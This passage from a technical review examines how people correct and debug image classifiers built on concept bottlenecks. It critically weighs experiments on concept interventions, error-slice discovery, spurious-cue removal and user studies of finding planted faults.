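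With this realignment, a sequentially trained CBM reached 93.9% accuracy on CUB after about 16 corrections, compared with about 24 without it. On the animal pictures of AwA2, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. Both are reductions of roughly a third. The paper's larger figure, a reduction of more than 70%, refers to the error in the concept scores on AwA2.

Results on CUB probably overstate the benefit of this method. When every bird of a species has the same concept values, a few corrections can identify the species and therefore all its other attributes, so the network can learn much stronger relations between concepts than real photographs would support. The gains were smaller on CelebA, where labels describe individual pictures. Realignment reduced the total concept error along the curve from 6.71 to 3.15 on CUB, but only from 1.59 to 1.52 on CelebA. Singhi and colleagues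 attribute the smaller gains to CelebA's few and noisy concepts, which could also explain the difference.

The network also adapts to the order in which it receives corrections. When the test corrections came in random order, a network trained with the uncertainty rule did worse than one trained with random order. People who check whatever they happen to notice might therefore get less help than the curves suggest.

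### Reusing a correction on similar pictures

An ordinary correction affects only the model's answer for the picture being corrected. Steinmann and colleagues built a concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M) to reuse corrections on similar pictures. When a user corrects a picture, CB2M stores the correction together with the activations that enter the encoder's last layer. For each new picture, it measures the distance between the new activations and those of every stored mistake. If the nearest mistake is close enough, CB2M applies its correction automatically. Steinmann and colleagues set the distance cut-off as high as they could without lowering overall accuracy.

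The experiments tested the memory on CUB and on two sets of handwritten digits. For the digits, the concepts are 0 to 9 and the model has to decide whether the number is odd or even. In one set, 95% of the nines were removed from the training data. In the other, the digits' colours were a spurious cue. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary CBM after further training on the same corrected pictures.

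| Test | Ordinary CBM | With memory | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, altered copies | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The test on digits with few nines gives the best evidence for the memory, because corrections made on one set of pictures helped with different ones. The CUB test was much easier. Steinmann and colleagues stored corrections for the test photographs, then tested the model on blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies. This shows that the memory can recognise altered copies of photographs it has stored, but not that a correction for one gull helps with another. On the coloured digits, further training worked far better than the memory.

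A user can add a correction to the memory without retraining the model, and can look through the stored corrections and delete a bad one. But Steinmann and colleagues assume that users enter correct values. A wrong correction in CB2M can spoil the answer for every similar picture until somebody finds it, whereas in an ordinary CBM it spoils only one answer.

### Correcting one region

A single score for "a flashing light" doesn't let the user say where the light is. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) give each concept a map instead. To make the training data for these maps, they draw a red circle at each position of a seven-by-seven grid on a picture, one at a time, and use CLIP to measure how well each concept fits the circled area. The finished model, SALF-CBM, produces a map for every concept, pools each map into one score, and computes the answer from those scores.

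A user can mark a region and change one concept only there:

new map = old map + β × *I*

*I* is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and β sets the size and direction of the change. In a model that pools by averaging, setting β to 1 for a region that covers 6 of the 49 positions raises the concept's overall score by 6/49, or about 0.12.

Benou and Riklin Raviv demonstrate a simulated correction on one error, a traffic light that the model classified as a parking meter. The map values around the lights were highest for concepts related to signs, which suggests the model had mistaken the lights for street signs. They raised the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region, and the model's answer changed to "traffic light". The region view helped explain the error. The repair is less informative, because they chose two concepts that they already knew the model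 associated with the right answer. One successful case is also not enough to estimate how often such edits work, or how often they make a correct answer wrong.

### Corrections that contain the answer

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026) simulates a correction by raising the score of every concept labelled as present by a fixed amount and leaving the other scores unchanged. On ImageNet, a small increase corrected 41% of the wrong answers but made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. On CUB, it corrected 61% of the wrong answers but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong.

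The paper also includes a control that earlier experiments lacked. The control raises the same number of scores per picture but shuffles which label goes with which concept, so the label "webbed feet" might raise the score for "red crown".

| Edit | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Small increase, labelled concepts | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Small increase, shuffled concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |
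| Increase four times as large, labelled concepts | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| All scores replaced with 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 58.6% |

The control shows that raising just any set of scores wouldn't help, but it doesn't rule out help from the class label. As the paper defines the concept labels, an object detector searches each picture only for the concepts listed for its true class. For a picture of a barber chair, it looks for things that belong with barber chairs. Raising the scores of the concepts it finds therefore pushes the model towards "barber chair", partly because those concepts are in the picture and partly because they came from the barber chair list. Shuffling the labels destroys both kinds of information, so the control can't separate their effects.

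A separate test suggests that much of the correction's gain comes from the list. Removing every concept that was not on the true class's list, without checking whether any concept was in the picture, raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, a gain of 4.6 points compared with 5.3 for the correction. A fairer experiment would have the detector search each picture for every concept in the vocabulary.

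The procedure in the last row of the table is the closest to Koh and colleagues' original, and it does great damage. According to the paper, this is because replacing every score discards differences in strength and treats everything the detector missed as absent. People checked a sample of concepts that the detector had never searched for but the model scored highly, and judged 73% of them to be present.

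Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use the answer more directly in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. Their system has a vision-language model write several captions for each picture, removes any class names, and has a text classifier predict the class from the captions alone. They also find the phrases that matter most to the classifier for each class by deleting phrases from captions and measuring how far the raw score for the class falls.

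To test corrections, they took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and added the most important phrase for the true class to every caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB. The paper calls this human intervention, but no person took part, and a person would have had to know the correct class to do the same. The procedure also adds the phrase whether or not it describes the picture. The gains of 12 to 14 points, equal to about a quarter to a third of the errors, are modest for such a strong hint. Adding the top phrase of a wrong class would have been a useful comparison, since it would show how easily any hint can sway the classifier.

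### Users who make mistakes

In June 2026, Skirzyński and colleagues released a benchmark in which they control the concepts, the rule and the user's accuracy. One task is to sort pictures of invented robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. Because the researchers wrote the rule that decides the type, each robot has its own true concept values, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

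The experiments compared three simulated users. One is always right, one is right 80% of the time on every concept, and one is a language model that is given the picture and is also right about 80% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a standard CBM that has all the concepts in the rule. An ordinary network scored 88%.

| Simulated user | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
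|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

More corrections never hurt when the user is perfect, but with the 80% user, corrections after the first undo part of its gain, probably because the user starts to overrule scores that were already right. This is a serious problem for the standard curves, which reach their best value at the largest number of corrections, where a fallible user may do worse than after a single correction.

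The second and third users are about equally accurate, but only one of them helps, because they get different concepts wrong. The encoder can't detect whether a robot has knees, so that concept needs correcting most often, and the language model also does no better than guessing on it. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two users' answers about knees, the users' gains swapped too. A user's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the value of their corrections if the user and the model tend to get the same concepts wrong.

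The benchmark also tests imperfect concept lists. In one version, the training pictures show only six of the ten kinds of robot foot, and the list has a concept for each of those six. A simulated user who corrected every concept raised the CBM's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network's. Of the test robots, 40% had a kind of foot that was not on the list, and the user had no way to enter it. After the corrections, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

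When CLIP supplied the concept labels for training, a perfect simulated user's corrections reduced the model's accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8% after one correction and to 53.6% after all of them. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when Skirzyński and colleagues merely rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1, which shows that leakage was the cause. They observed the same kind of drop on two real datasets.

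The benchmark's other task, the Sudoku check described earlier, puts a price on the user's effort. The model decides the boards it is sure of and passes the rest to a person, who can check any of the 27 concepts. The measure is

work saved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts a person checks

with the model required to be right on 99% of the boards it decides. On blurry pictures, a standard CBM decided 58.8% of the boards unaided. With up to three checks on each remaining board it decided 70.6%, and with all 27 checks it decided 88.5%. The work saved was 66.6% in both cases, so the extra checking cost as much as it gained. An accuracy curve would have shown only the improvement.

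Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their tasks are simpler than real ones and may overstate the savings. Their simulated 80% user makes errors at random, at the same rate from the first picture to the last. Steinmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost focus when they had to give the same feedback repeatedly.

### One answer at a time

Each correction repairs only one answer, so a model can have an excellent curve despite a systematic fault. If an encoder mistakes water for webbed feet, a simulated user can correct the webbed-feet value for 1,000 landbirds pictured by lakes without anyone noticing the pattern. The curve can also understate the value of a model whose fault is easy to see. In the ECTP example, no correction to a true value repairs the answer, so the picture counts as a failure, even though the table clearly shows the lake as the source of the error.

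CB2M comes closest to using corrections to find a pattern. Steinmann and colleagues trained a model on CUB pictures with a small patch in the corner, coloured differently for each species, and removed the patches from the test pictures. CB2M compared new pictures with a few stored mistakes made without the patches, and predicted which answers were wrong better than a method based on the model's confidence. It scored 85.1 against 77.4, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. But CB2M only flags pictures the model is likely to get wrong, so a person would still have to work out that the missing patches were the reason.

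Changing the rule has a longer-lasting effect, and the few tests of such changes show why they need to be checked on many pictures. The multimodal CBM sometimes misclassified a barber chair as a barbershop because it associated "a customer" more strongly with the shop. Giving both classes the same value for that concept corrected five answers in a sample of 100 but made two others wrong.

Skirzyński and colleagues tried a change that a sensible expert might make to the robot model. Knees occur in both types of robot and the encoder can't detect them, so they barred the model from counting knees as evidence against a type, which set the weight to zero. This made the model more accurate before any corrections. But knees matter in the true rule, and the model could no longer benefit when a user supplied the right value for them. Correcting every concept now raised accuracy by only one or two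 points instead of about eight, and left the model less accurate than the unchanged one.

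## Experiments with planted faults: finding them and removing them

Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule for Glorps and Drents themselves, so they could see what harm their edit to the knee weight had done. Experiments with planted faults depend on similar knowledge. Researchers know which pictures a model trained on Waterbirds is expected to fail on, so they can check whether a method finds those pictures, or how much better the model does on them after a repair.

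Most of these experiments use the same few datasets. Besides Waterbirds, researchers use MetaShift, a collection of ordinary photographs from which they pick cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors. They also use CelebA, in which very few of the men are blond. Nobody planted this fault, but researchers have known about it for years, so they use it as they use planted faults.

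### Earlier ways to find error slices

Domino (2022) clusters pictures in CLIP's latent space, favouring groups of pictures that the model gets wrong in similar ways. It then picks the phrase that best fits each group, such as "a photo of a bird in bamboo forest". Jain and colleagues (2023) instead looked in the same space for one direction per class that separates the pictures a model gets wrong from those it gets right. The result resembles a CAV, with failures and successes in place of examples with and without a concept.

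Abid and colleagues proposed conceptual counterfactual explanations in 2022 to explain individual mistakes. The method moves the activations of an image the model misclassified along a set of CAVs to find a small change that would correct the answer. If adding "snow" corrects it, the model may be relying on snow to recognise the correct class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the 170 visual concepts for one of their post-hoc CBMs from this work.

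GEORGE, from 2020, reduces the model's own activations to two dimensions and clusters the pictures within each class. It doesn't use phrases or concepts, so the user has to work out what the pictures in each cluster have in common.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to methods that take their explanations from CLIP or a captioning model. Such an explanation may correctly describe the pictures in a group without describing what the faulty model computed from them. CB-SLICE instead takes its explanations from the concept layer of a concept bottleneck model, whose answers depend directly on the concept scores.

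### How CB-SLICE works

For each true class, the method averages each concept's expected change in target prediction (ECTP) over the validation pictures of that class that the CBM misclassifies, then keeps the ten concepts with the highest averages. On Waterbirds, clustering with this shorter list gave purer slices than clustering with all 116.

CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified pictures by their logits for the remaining concepts. Logits make differences in confidence easier to see, since scores of 0.90 and 0.99 become logits of 2.2 and 4.6. The method uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each slice as a cloud of points with its own centre and spread, and gives every picture a probability of belonging to each cloud.

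Pictures in a slice can have similar logits without sharing a mistake, so Konforti and colleagues train two small classifiers alongside the mixture. Both take only the slice probabilities as input. One predicts the true concept values, and the other predicts the values the CBM gave. This favours slices in which, for example, the encoder predicted "medium size" for every picture but none of them has it.

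To name a slice, the method repeats the ECTP calculation with slice membership as the outcome. It measures how much setting a concept to 0 or 1 would change a picture's probability of belonging to the slice, and averages this change over the slice's members. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords. The user sees whether the model predicted each keyword as present or absent, and whether that prediction was right.

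Some slices contain only unrelated errors, so CB-SLICE also ranks the slices. It ranks a slice higher if the model gives its members the same wrong answer and they lie close together, and it lowers the scores of very small slices.

### Scores on known faults

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. In the artificial one, the model has to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. They coloured 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red and made (2, 2) pairs rare, so a model should fail on (2, 2) pairs and on (1, 1) pairs that aren't red.

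The main score, Precision@10, matches each known group with the discovered slice whose ten most typical pictures include the most members of that group, then averages the share of members in those ten pictures across groups. If the best slice for landbirds on water has nine out of ten, and the best slice for waterbirds on land has seven, the score is 0.8. The second score, purity, is the share of all the pictures in the matched slices that belong to the known group. The table gives both scores, in that order, for CBMs with sequential training.

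| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Digit sums | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

On MetaShift, GEORGE matched CB-SLICE's Precision@10 without using any concepts. With joint training, CB-SLICE was ahead there too, with 0.91 to GEORGE's 0.84.

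CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it sorts only the misclassified pictures, while the other methods must also handle the correctly classified ones. Konforti and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for its better results, and the accuracy figures in their appendix show how large the advantage is. On Waterbirds, the two known groups make up about 5% of the validation pictures (199 of 3,696) but about 44% of the sequential CBM's roughly 115 errors. Putting all the misclassified landbirds in one slice would give a purity of about 0.9, since some 28 of the 31 are on water. Doing the same with the misclassified waterbirds would give about 0.27. The average, 0.59, is much closer to CB-SLICE's 0.70 than to Domino's 0.17.

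CB-SLICE also produced more slices on Waterbirds: ten, compared with four for Domino and six for GEORGE. Since Precision@10 counts only the best match for each group, a method with more slices has more chances of a good match. A fairer test would give every method the same errors and the same number of slices.

### Bird size and background

One of the Waterbirds slices contains landbirds that the CBM classified as waterbirds. The keywords point mainly to the birds' size, which the encoder had wrongly predicted as "medium size", rather than to the water, the cause one would expect from how the dataset was made. This mistake matters because about 94% of the pictures labelled "medium size" show waterbirds, as do close to 100% of those that also have a lake in the background. Konforti and colleagues add that the CBM correctly classifies about 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone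 can't explain the failures.

The finding gives a user something more specific to work on than "water", but it doesn't rule out the background as a cause of the errors. The sequential CBM misclassified 0.1% of the landbirds on land and 18% of those on water. The encoder may have got the size wrong because of the lake, much as Koh and colleagues' encoder made more concept errors when they reshuffled the backgrounds. Because the birds in Waterbirds are cut-outs, researchers could test this directly by pasting the same birds onto a forest and checking whether the encoder still predicts "medium size".

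In other slices, the encoder predicted the keywords correctly, so the fault lies in the label predictor. The CBM misclassified every (1, 1) pair without the red colour, even though it predicted both digits correctly. Its training data contained many ones in other pairs but hardly any uncoloured pairs of ones, so it learned a bad rule for them. A user who knows this can collect more examples of the uncoloured pair instead of working on digit recognition.

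### Slices that match no known fault

The slices that nobody planted are the most interesting to someone with a faulty model of their own. In the digit task, CB-SLICE grouped pictures in which the encoder misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model output 5 instead of 6. In another slice, the encoder misclassified the right-hand digit of (0, 2) as 0. Konforti and colleagues evaluated these slices only by looking at examples, since there is no known group to compare them with.

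The examples are plausible, but they rest on few pictures. The CBM was right on 97.2% of the 250 validation pictures showing (0, 2), so it made only seven errors. A handful of badly written twos could produce the same slice by chance. A simple test, which wouldn't require a planted fault, would be to check whether the mistake is equally common among new pictures of (0, 2).

The faults may also be worse in the CBM than in the network a user cares about. Konforti and colleagues suggest that people can build a CBM specifically to analyse a dataset or its failures. But the fault is easier to find in their sequential CBM partly because it is more severe there. That model classified 47.7% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 75.0% for their ordinary network.

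### Why deleting a concept is not enough

Once a user has identified a spurious cue, the obvious repair is to delete the matching concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in a study where users edited post-hoc CBMs by giving feedback on concepts. They report "significant performance gains" without retraining the model or using data from the new setting where it had to work. If this held generally, users could repair a model in the time it takes to read its list of concepts.

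In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to mark the spurious concepts in a post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds. Deleting those concepts, however, lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%.

Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion can fail. The first is that the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it can't classify well with the rest. Their post-hoc CBMs used only about 10 to 30 concepts, so losing a few strong ones did a lot of damage. They also tested PIP-Net, a network that learns typical image patches, called prototypes, and uses them as concepts. It had 100 to 200 prototypes, and deleting the marked ones raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.5 points.

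The other reason is that the remaining concepts may carry the same information. Before the repair, "forest" and "tree" were among the five strongest concepts for landbirds in the post-hoc CBM. After deletion and ordinary retraining, "bamboo" and "green primary color" had joined the top five. Bamboo forest is one of the land backgrounds, so the model was still using the background, through different concepts. Ordinary retraining encourages this because the background still predicts the label in the training data.

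### CBDebug: label, reweight, augment, retrain

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the deleted concepts no longer predict the label. It first labels the pictures using the model's own concept scores. When a student marks "beach" and "forest" as spurious, CBDebug looks up both concepts' scores for every training picture, so a few clicks give all 4,795 pictures approximate background labels.

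The next step is to weight the pictures. CBDebug pairs each picture's scores for the deleted concepts with its class label, then makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random. Shuffling breaks any link between background and class. A classifier then learns to tell the two copies apart. If η is the probability it gives that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is

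*u* = η / (1 − η)

Pairs that are more common in the real data than after shuffling get a weight below 1, and pairs that are rarer in the real data get a weight above 1.

Suppose a training set has 500 pictures of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and 95% of each class is on the matching background. Then 500 pictures have water and 500 have land. After shuffling, each combination of bird and background should occur about 250 times.

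| Combination | Real data | Shuffled data | η | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 250 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 250 | 0.91 | 10 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 250 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 250 | 0.91 | 10 | 250 |

For a waterbird on land, η is 250 / (250 + 25), or 0.91, which gives a weight of 10. In the weighted data, half of each class is on water, so the background does not help predict the class.

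The weights are less effective on the real Waterbirds data. For one of the students, Enouen and Galhotra report average weights of 0.6 for waterbirds on water, 7.1 for waterbirds on land, 1.1 for landbirds on land and 2.9 for landbirds on water. With exact background labels, the same calculation would have given about 0.27, 14.7, 0.78 and 5.2. Under the reported weights, the share of birds on water falls from 95% to about 61% for waterbirds and rises from 5% to about 12% for landbirds. The weighting therefore considerably weakened the link between bird type and background but didn't remove it, probably partly because the concept scores measure the background imprecisely.

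Large weights also make training unstable. In the invented example, 25 pictures count as 250, so one odd picture of a waterbird on land could have a large influence. CBDebug therefore also alters pictures with low weights, which are most likely to follow the spurious pattern. The probability of altering a picture falls from 1 for the lowest weight to 0 for the highest. CBDebug usually squares this probability, which makes alteration less likely for pictures with intermediate weights. For a post-hoc CBM, it blends the picture with an image of a randomly chosen deleted concept, in a ratio of three to one. For example, a faint bamboo forest may appear in a picture of a waterbird on a lake, while the label stays the same. For PIP-Net, it pastes patches showing the unwanted concepts into the picture.

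Finally, CBDebug retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures. It updates the whole network in PIP-Net but only the linear label predictor in a post-hoc CBM.

### Results with human and automated feedback

The table shows worst-group accuracy after the six students had marked concepts in each model.

| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
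|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Full CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug beat deletion and ordinary retraining in all four cases. The post-hoc CBM gained 26 points on Waterbirds, but it was very poor to begin with. Even after the repair, its worst-group accuracy was about the same as guessing between two classes, and lower than the unrepaired ResNet50's 60.0%. The result also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The PIP-Net result is more useful because CBDebug improved a reasonable model by 7.5 points, although Sagawa and colleagues reached 84.6% on a different network with exact group labels.

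Enouen and Galhotra also compared CBDebug with two methods that need no human feedback. One of them, Learning from Failure, deliberately trains a biased model and gives more weight to the pictures this model does poorly on. With PIP-Net, it reached 75.4% on Waterbirds, four points less than CBDebug, and 56.0% on MetaShift, where the difference of 1.3 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Marking concepts thus helped on Waterbirds but made little or no difference on MetaShift. It also lets the user decide which cues to remove, whereas Learning from Failure acts on whatever its biased model picks up.

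The students' average agreement on which PIP-Net prototypes were spurious was 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift. For the post-hoc CBM's text concepts, it was only 51% and 45%. Enouen and Galhotra point out that the repair can still work when users disagree. One possible reason is that background concepts overlap, so marking "lake" but not "harbor" may still give most pictures a usable background label.

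They then replaced the students with GPT-3.5, which judged each text concept from its name. On Waterbirds, deleting the concepts it marked reduced worst-group accuracy to 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. On MetaShift, CBDebug reached 87.5%. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair, it raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The weights alone did slightly better than full CBDebug on Waterbirds and CelebA.

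These results suggest that a language model can replace a person when the concepts have clear names and common sense is enough to spot the fault. Seeing that "beach" isn't part of a bird requires no knowledge of the model. For the same reason, the experiment reveals little about cases where a concept's name doesn't match what it measures.

### Prototypes and forbidden patches

PIP-Net is one of several prototype networks, which classify a picture by how closely its regions match learned patches, called prototypes. A prototype may capture a spurious cue, such as a patch of sky or a watermark. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, which lets the user mark such prototypes as forbidden. It cuts the marked patches out of the training pictures and retrains the network with a penalty on any prototype that resembles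 them. The user can also mark good prototypes, and the retraining then rewards the network for keeping them.

Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species from CUB and added a coloured square to every training picture of three of them, using a different colour for each species. The test pictures had no squares. A network given one forbidden patch for each coloured square did as well as one trained on clean pictures. A rival method, which requires a person to mark the relevant pixels in each picture, did worse even when every training picture was marked. The researchers supplied the forbidden patches themselves, so the experiment tested removing the faults but not finding them.

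Natural backgrounds were harder. The researchers chose five species for which the background had a strong influence, and repeated the cycle of inspection and retraining until no prototype looked spurious. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. After the user forbade tree branches for one species, the network started using a chain that often appeared in the same pictures, so stopping after one round would have replaced one spurious cue with another.

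They also tried the method on chest x-rays, where a model can learn to recognise COVID-19 from text or other marks on the image. The test images came from different collections than the training images. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement, but the classifier was still weak.

Enouen and Galhotra found no benefit from ProtoPDebug on PIP-Net. Worst-group accuracy was 71.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 71.9% without repair, and stayed at 52.4% on MetaShift. Bontempelli and colleagues had used a network with only two prototypes per class, where forbidding one patch can remove most of the model's access to a cue. With over 100 prototypes, others may still detect the cue. As in any such comparison, Enouen and Galhotra may also have tuned ProtoPDebug less carefully than their own method.

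### Repairing a network that has no concept layer

The repairs so far require a model that already uses concepts or prototypes. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to transfer a repair to an ordinary network. Their fully automatic method, CBM-HNMU, finds the classes the network most often confuses and trains a small CBM to imitate its scores for those classes. It then deletes the concepts that most lower the right class's score or raise a wrong class's score, and trains the original network to match the edited CBM on the confused classes and its own earlier answers on all the others.

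The gains were small. On CIFAR-10, the largest was 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56%, and the average for each of six networks was about one point. As a control, Xiong and colleagues also deleted random concepts. Over two networks and three datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for deleting the chosen concepts. About two fifths of the gain therefore came from the rest of the procedure, which includes extra training on the validation pictures.

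No one planted a fault in these networks, so we can't check whether the deleted concepts had caused the errors. Xiong and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to rate the concepts, and on average the volunteers found them relevant to both confused classes. But a concept can sound relevant and still be wrong. In the paper's main example, the network mistakes a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the method deletes "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A spadix is the fleshy spike found in plants such as the arum lily. Neither the sword lily nor the bougainvillea has one, so the concept can't have meant what its name says, although deleting it may have helped.

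### Moving points in latent space

Two other tools let people change a network's latent space without naming any concepts. *SpaceEditing* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2022) shows each picture as a thumbnail on a flat map of the latent space. The user drags pictures to where they belong, and the tool then retrains the network to bring each moved picture's activations closer to those of its new neighbours. It also highlights misclassified pictures and draws a guide towards the correct class.

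Wei and colleagues tried it with eight users on small datasets. One user was an archaeologist who sorted ancient Chinese bronzes by period, a task where the user has knowledge that the network lacks. He noticed that the network confused late Shang and early Western Zhou pieces, and compared the shapes and decoration of the ambiguous ones to decide where to move them. The classes separated more clearly after retraining, and the accuracy curves for all three datasets were better than those from retraining without edits. But the guide shows where the correct class lies, so these curves don't measure how much the archaeologist's own knowledge added.

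Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025), in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, tested a similar tool with 14 participants, who could rearrange the map at four points during training. The best runs beat ordinary training by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 photographs and by about 2.2 points on wearable-sensor data. Most participants pulled each class into a tighter cluster or moved the classes further apart. A formula could do the same without a person, and the study didn't test one for comparison, so the gains may not be due to human intuition. Geissler and colleagues also warn that participants sometimes imposed their own ideas on the data, for example by grouping animals on one side and vehicles on the other.

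Neither tool has been tested on a planted fault. A map can show that two classes overlap, but it has no label such as "water background" to suggest why, so the user has to infer the reason from the pictures.

### Faults that are not on the list

These experiments favoured CB-SLICE and CBDebug because the researchers made sure the vocabulary included the fault. Konforti and colleagues added "bamboo forest", "forest", "lake" and "ocean" to CUB's 112 attributes by hand, and gave the digit model a concept for "red". Enouen and Galhotra told the students that they had "seeded" the post-hoc CBM's vocabulary with potentially spurious candidates, and explained the problem with the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow. The students had to pick out spurious concepts from a list, which is easier than spotting a fault that nobody has mentioned.

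Without the right concept, the explanation could mislead. Suppose the gull classifier relies on the photographer's watermark but has no concept for it. Gulls without the watermark would produce errors, and CB-SLICE might still group them, but it could only choose keywords from the existing list. It might attribute the errors to "white belly" if the encoder often missed that concept in the same pictures. The user might then collect more pictures of white-bellied gulls, which would not help unless some of them lacked the watermark. In CBDebug, the user would have no watermark concept to mark. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs complete and accurate concept labels. A simple test of this problem would be to remove the four background concepts and run CB-SLICE on Waterbirds again.

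Prototype networks partly avoid this problem because they take their patches from the training pictures, so the user could see the chain without anyone first putting "chain" on a list. But a patch can only show something in a particular place in the picture. If all the gull pictures were slightly overexposed, each patch would still look like part of a gull.

The planted faults are also simple. Waterbirds and MetaShift each have two classes and one strong, easily recognised spurious cue. Enouen and Galhotra's test on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, was closer to a real problem, with seven possible spurious cues, including rulers, hair and ink marks. Random guessing scores 50 on the measure they used. The original post-hoc CBM scored 39.3, and CBDebug with GPT-3.5's feedback raised this to 58.0, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points over three runs.

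## Studies in which people search for a hidden fault

The students who tried CBDebug knew that the researchers had put spurious concepts on the list. The owner of a faulty model gets no such hint and may not know that anything is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone in that position. In their example, an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee x-rays, but nobody has told her that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

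### Models with a certified fault

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand x-rays, grade arthritis from knee x-rays and tell ten dog breeds apart. They planted a fault by adding a cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. Only the blur is easy to overlook.

A model does not necessarily use a cue that predicts the label, so the researchers measured each model's reliance on the cue with a spurious score. They took pictures without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. For example, if the tag's class is "pre-puberty" and adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such x-rays into that class, the score is 0.9. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.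 Since only the cue changes, a high score shows that the model uses it.

The researchers then compared three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that most affect an answer. TCAV scores each concept. For the hand x-rays, the concepts were the regions a radiologist checks, such as the wrist and finger joints, plus the planted cues. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on an answer.

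A heatmap can reveal that a model relies on a tag if the user knows about this cue and looks at pictures that contain it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, heatmaps from such models scored 0.47 to 0.88 against an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. When the cue was blur instead, they scored at most 0.35. However, heatmaps from models that ignored the tag also scored 0.41 to 0.81, so they often highlighted it too, which makes a highlighted tag weak evidence of a fault.

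TCAV scores for the cue itself distinguished faulty models from sound ones when the cue was a tag or a stripe, but not when it was blur. To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores for the other concepts. They found no significant difference between faulty and sound models for any cue. A user who tested only the wrist and the finger joints would therefore see much the same chart for both models.

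They also conclude that TCAV raises fewer false alarms than heatmaps. This is hard to reconcile with their reported result that, when the pictures contained the cue, their test could not distinguish the concept scores of sound models from those of faulty ones.

### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's answers, alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One randomly chosen group received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues. If an explanation works, people should give a faulty model a low rating. The table shows the median ratings.

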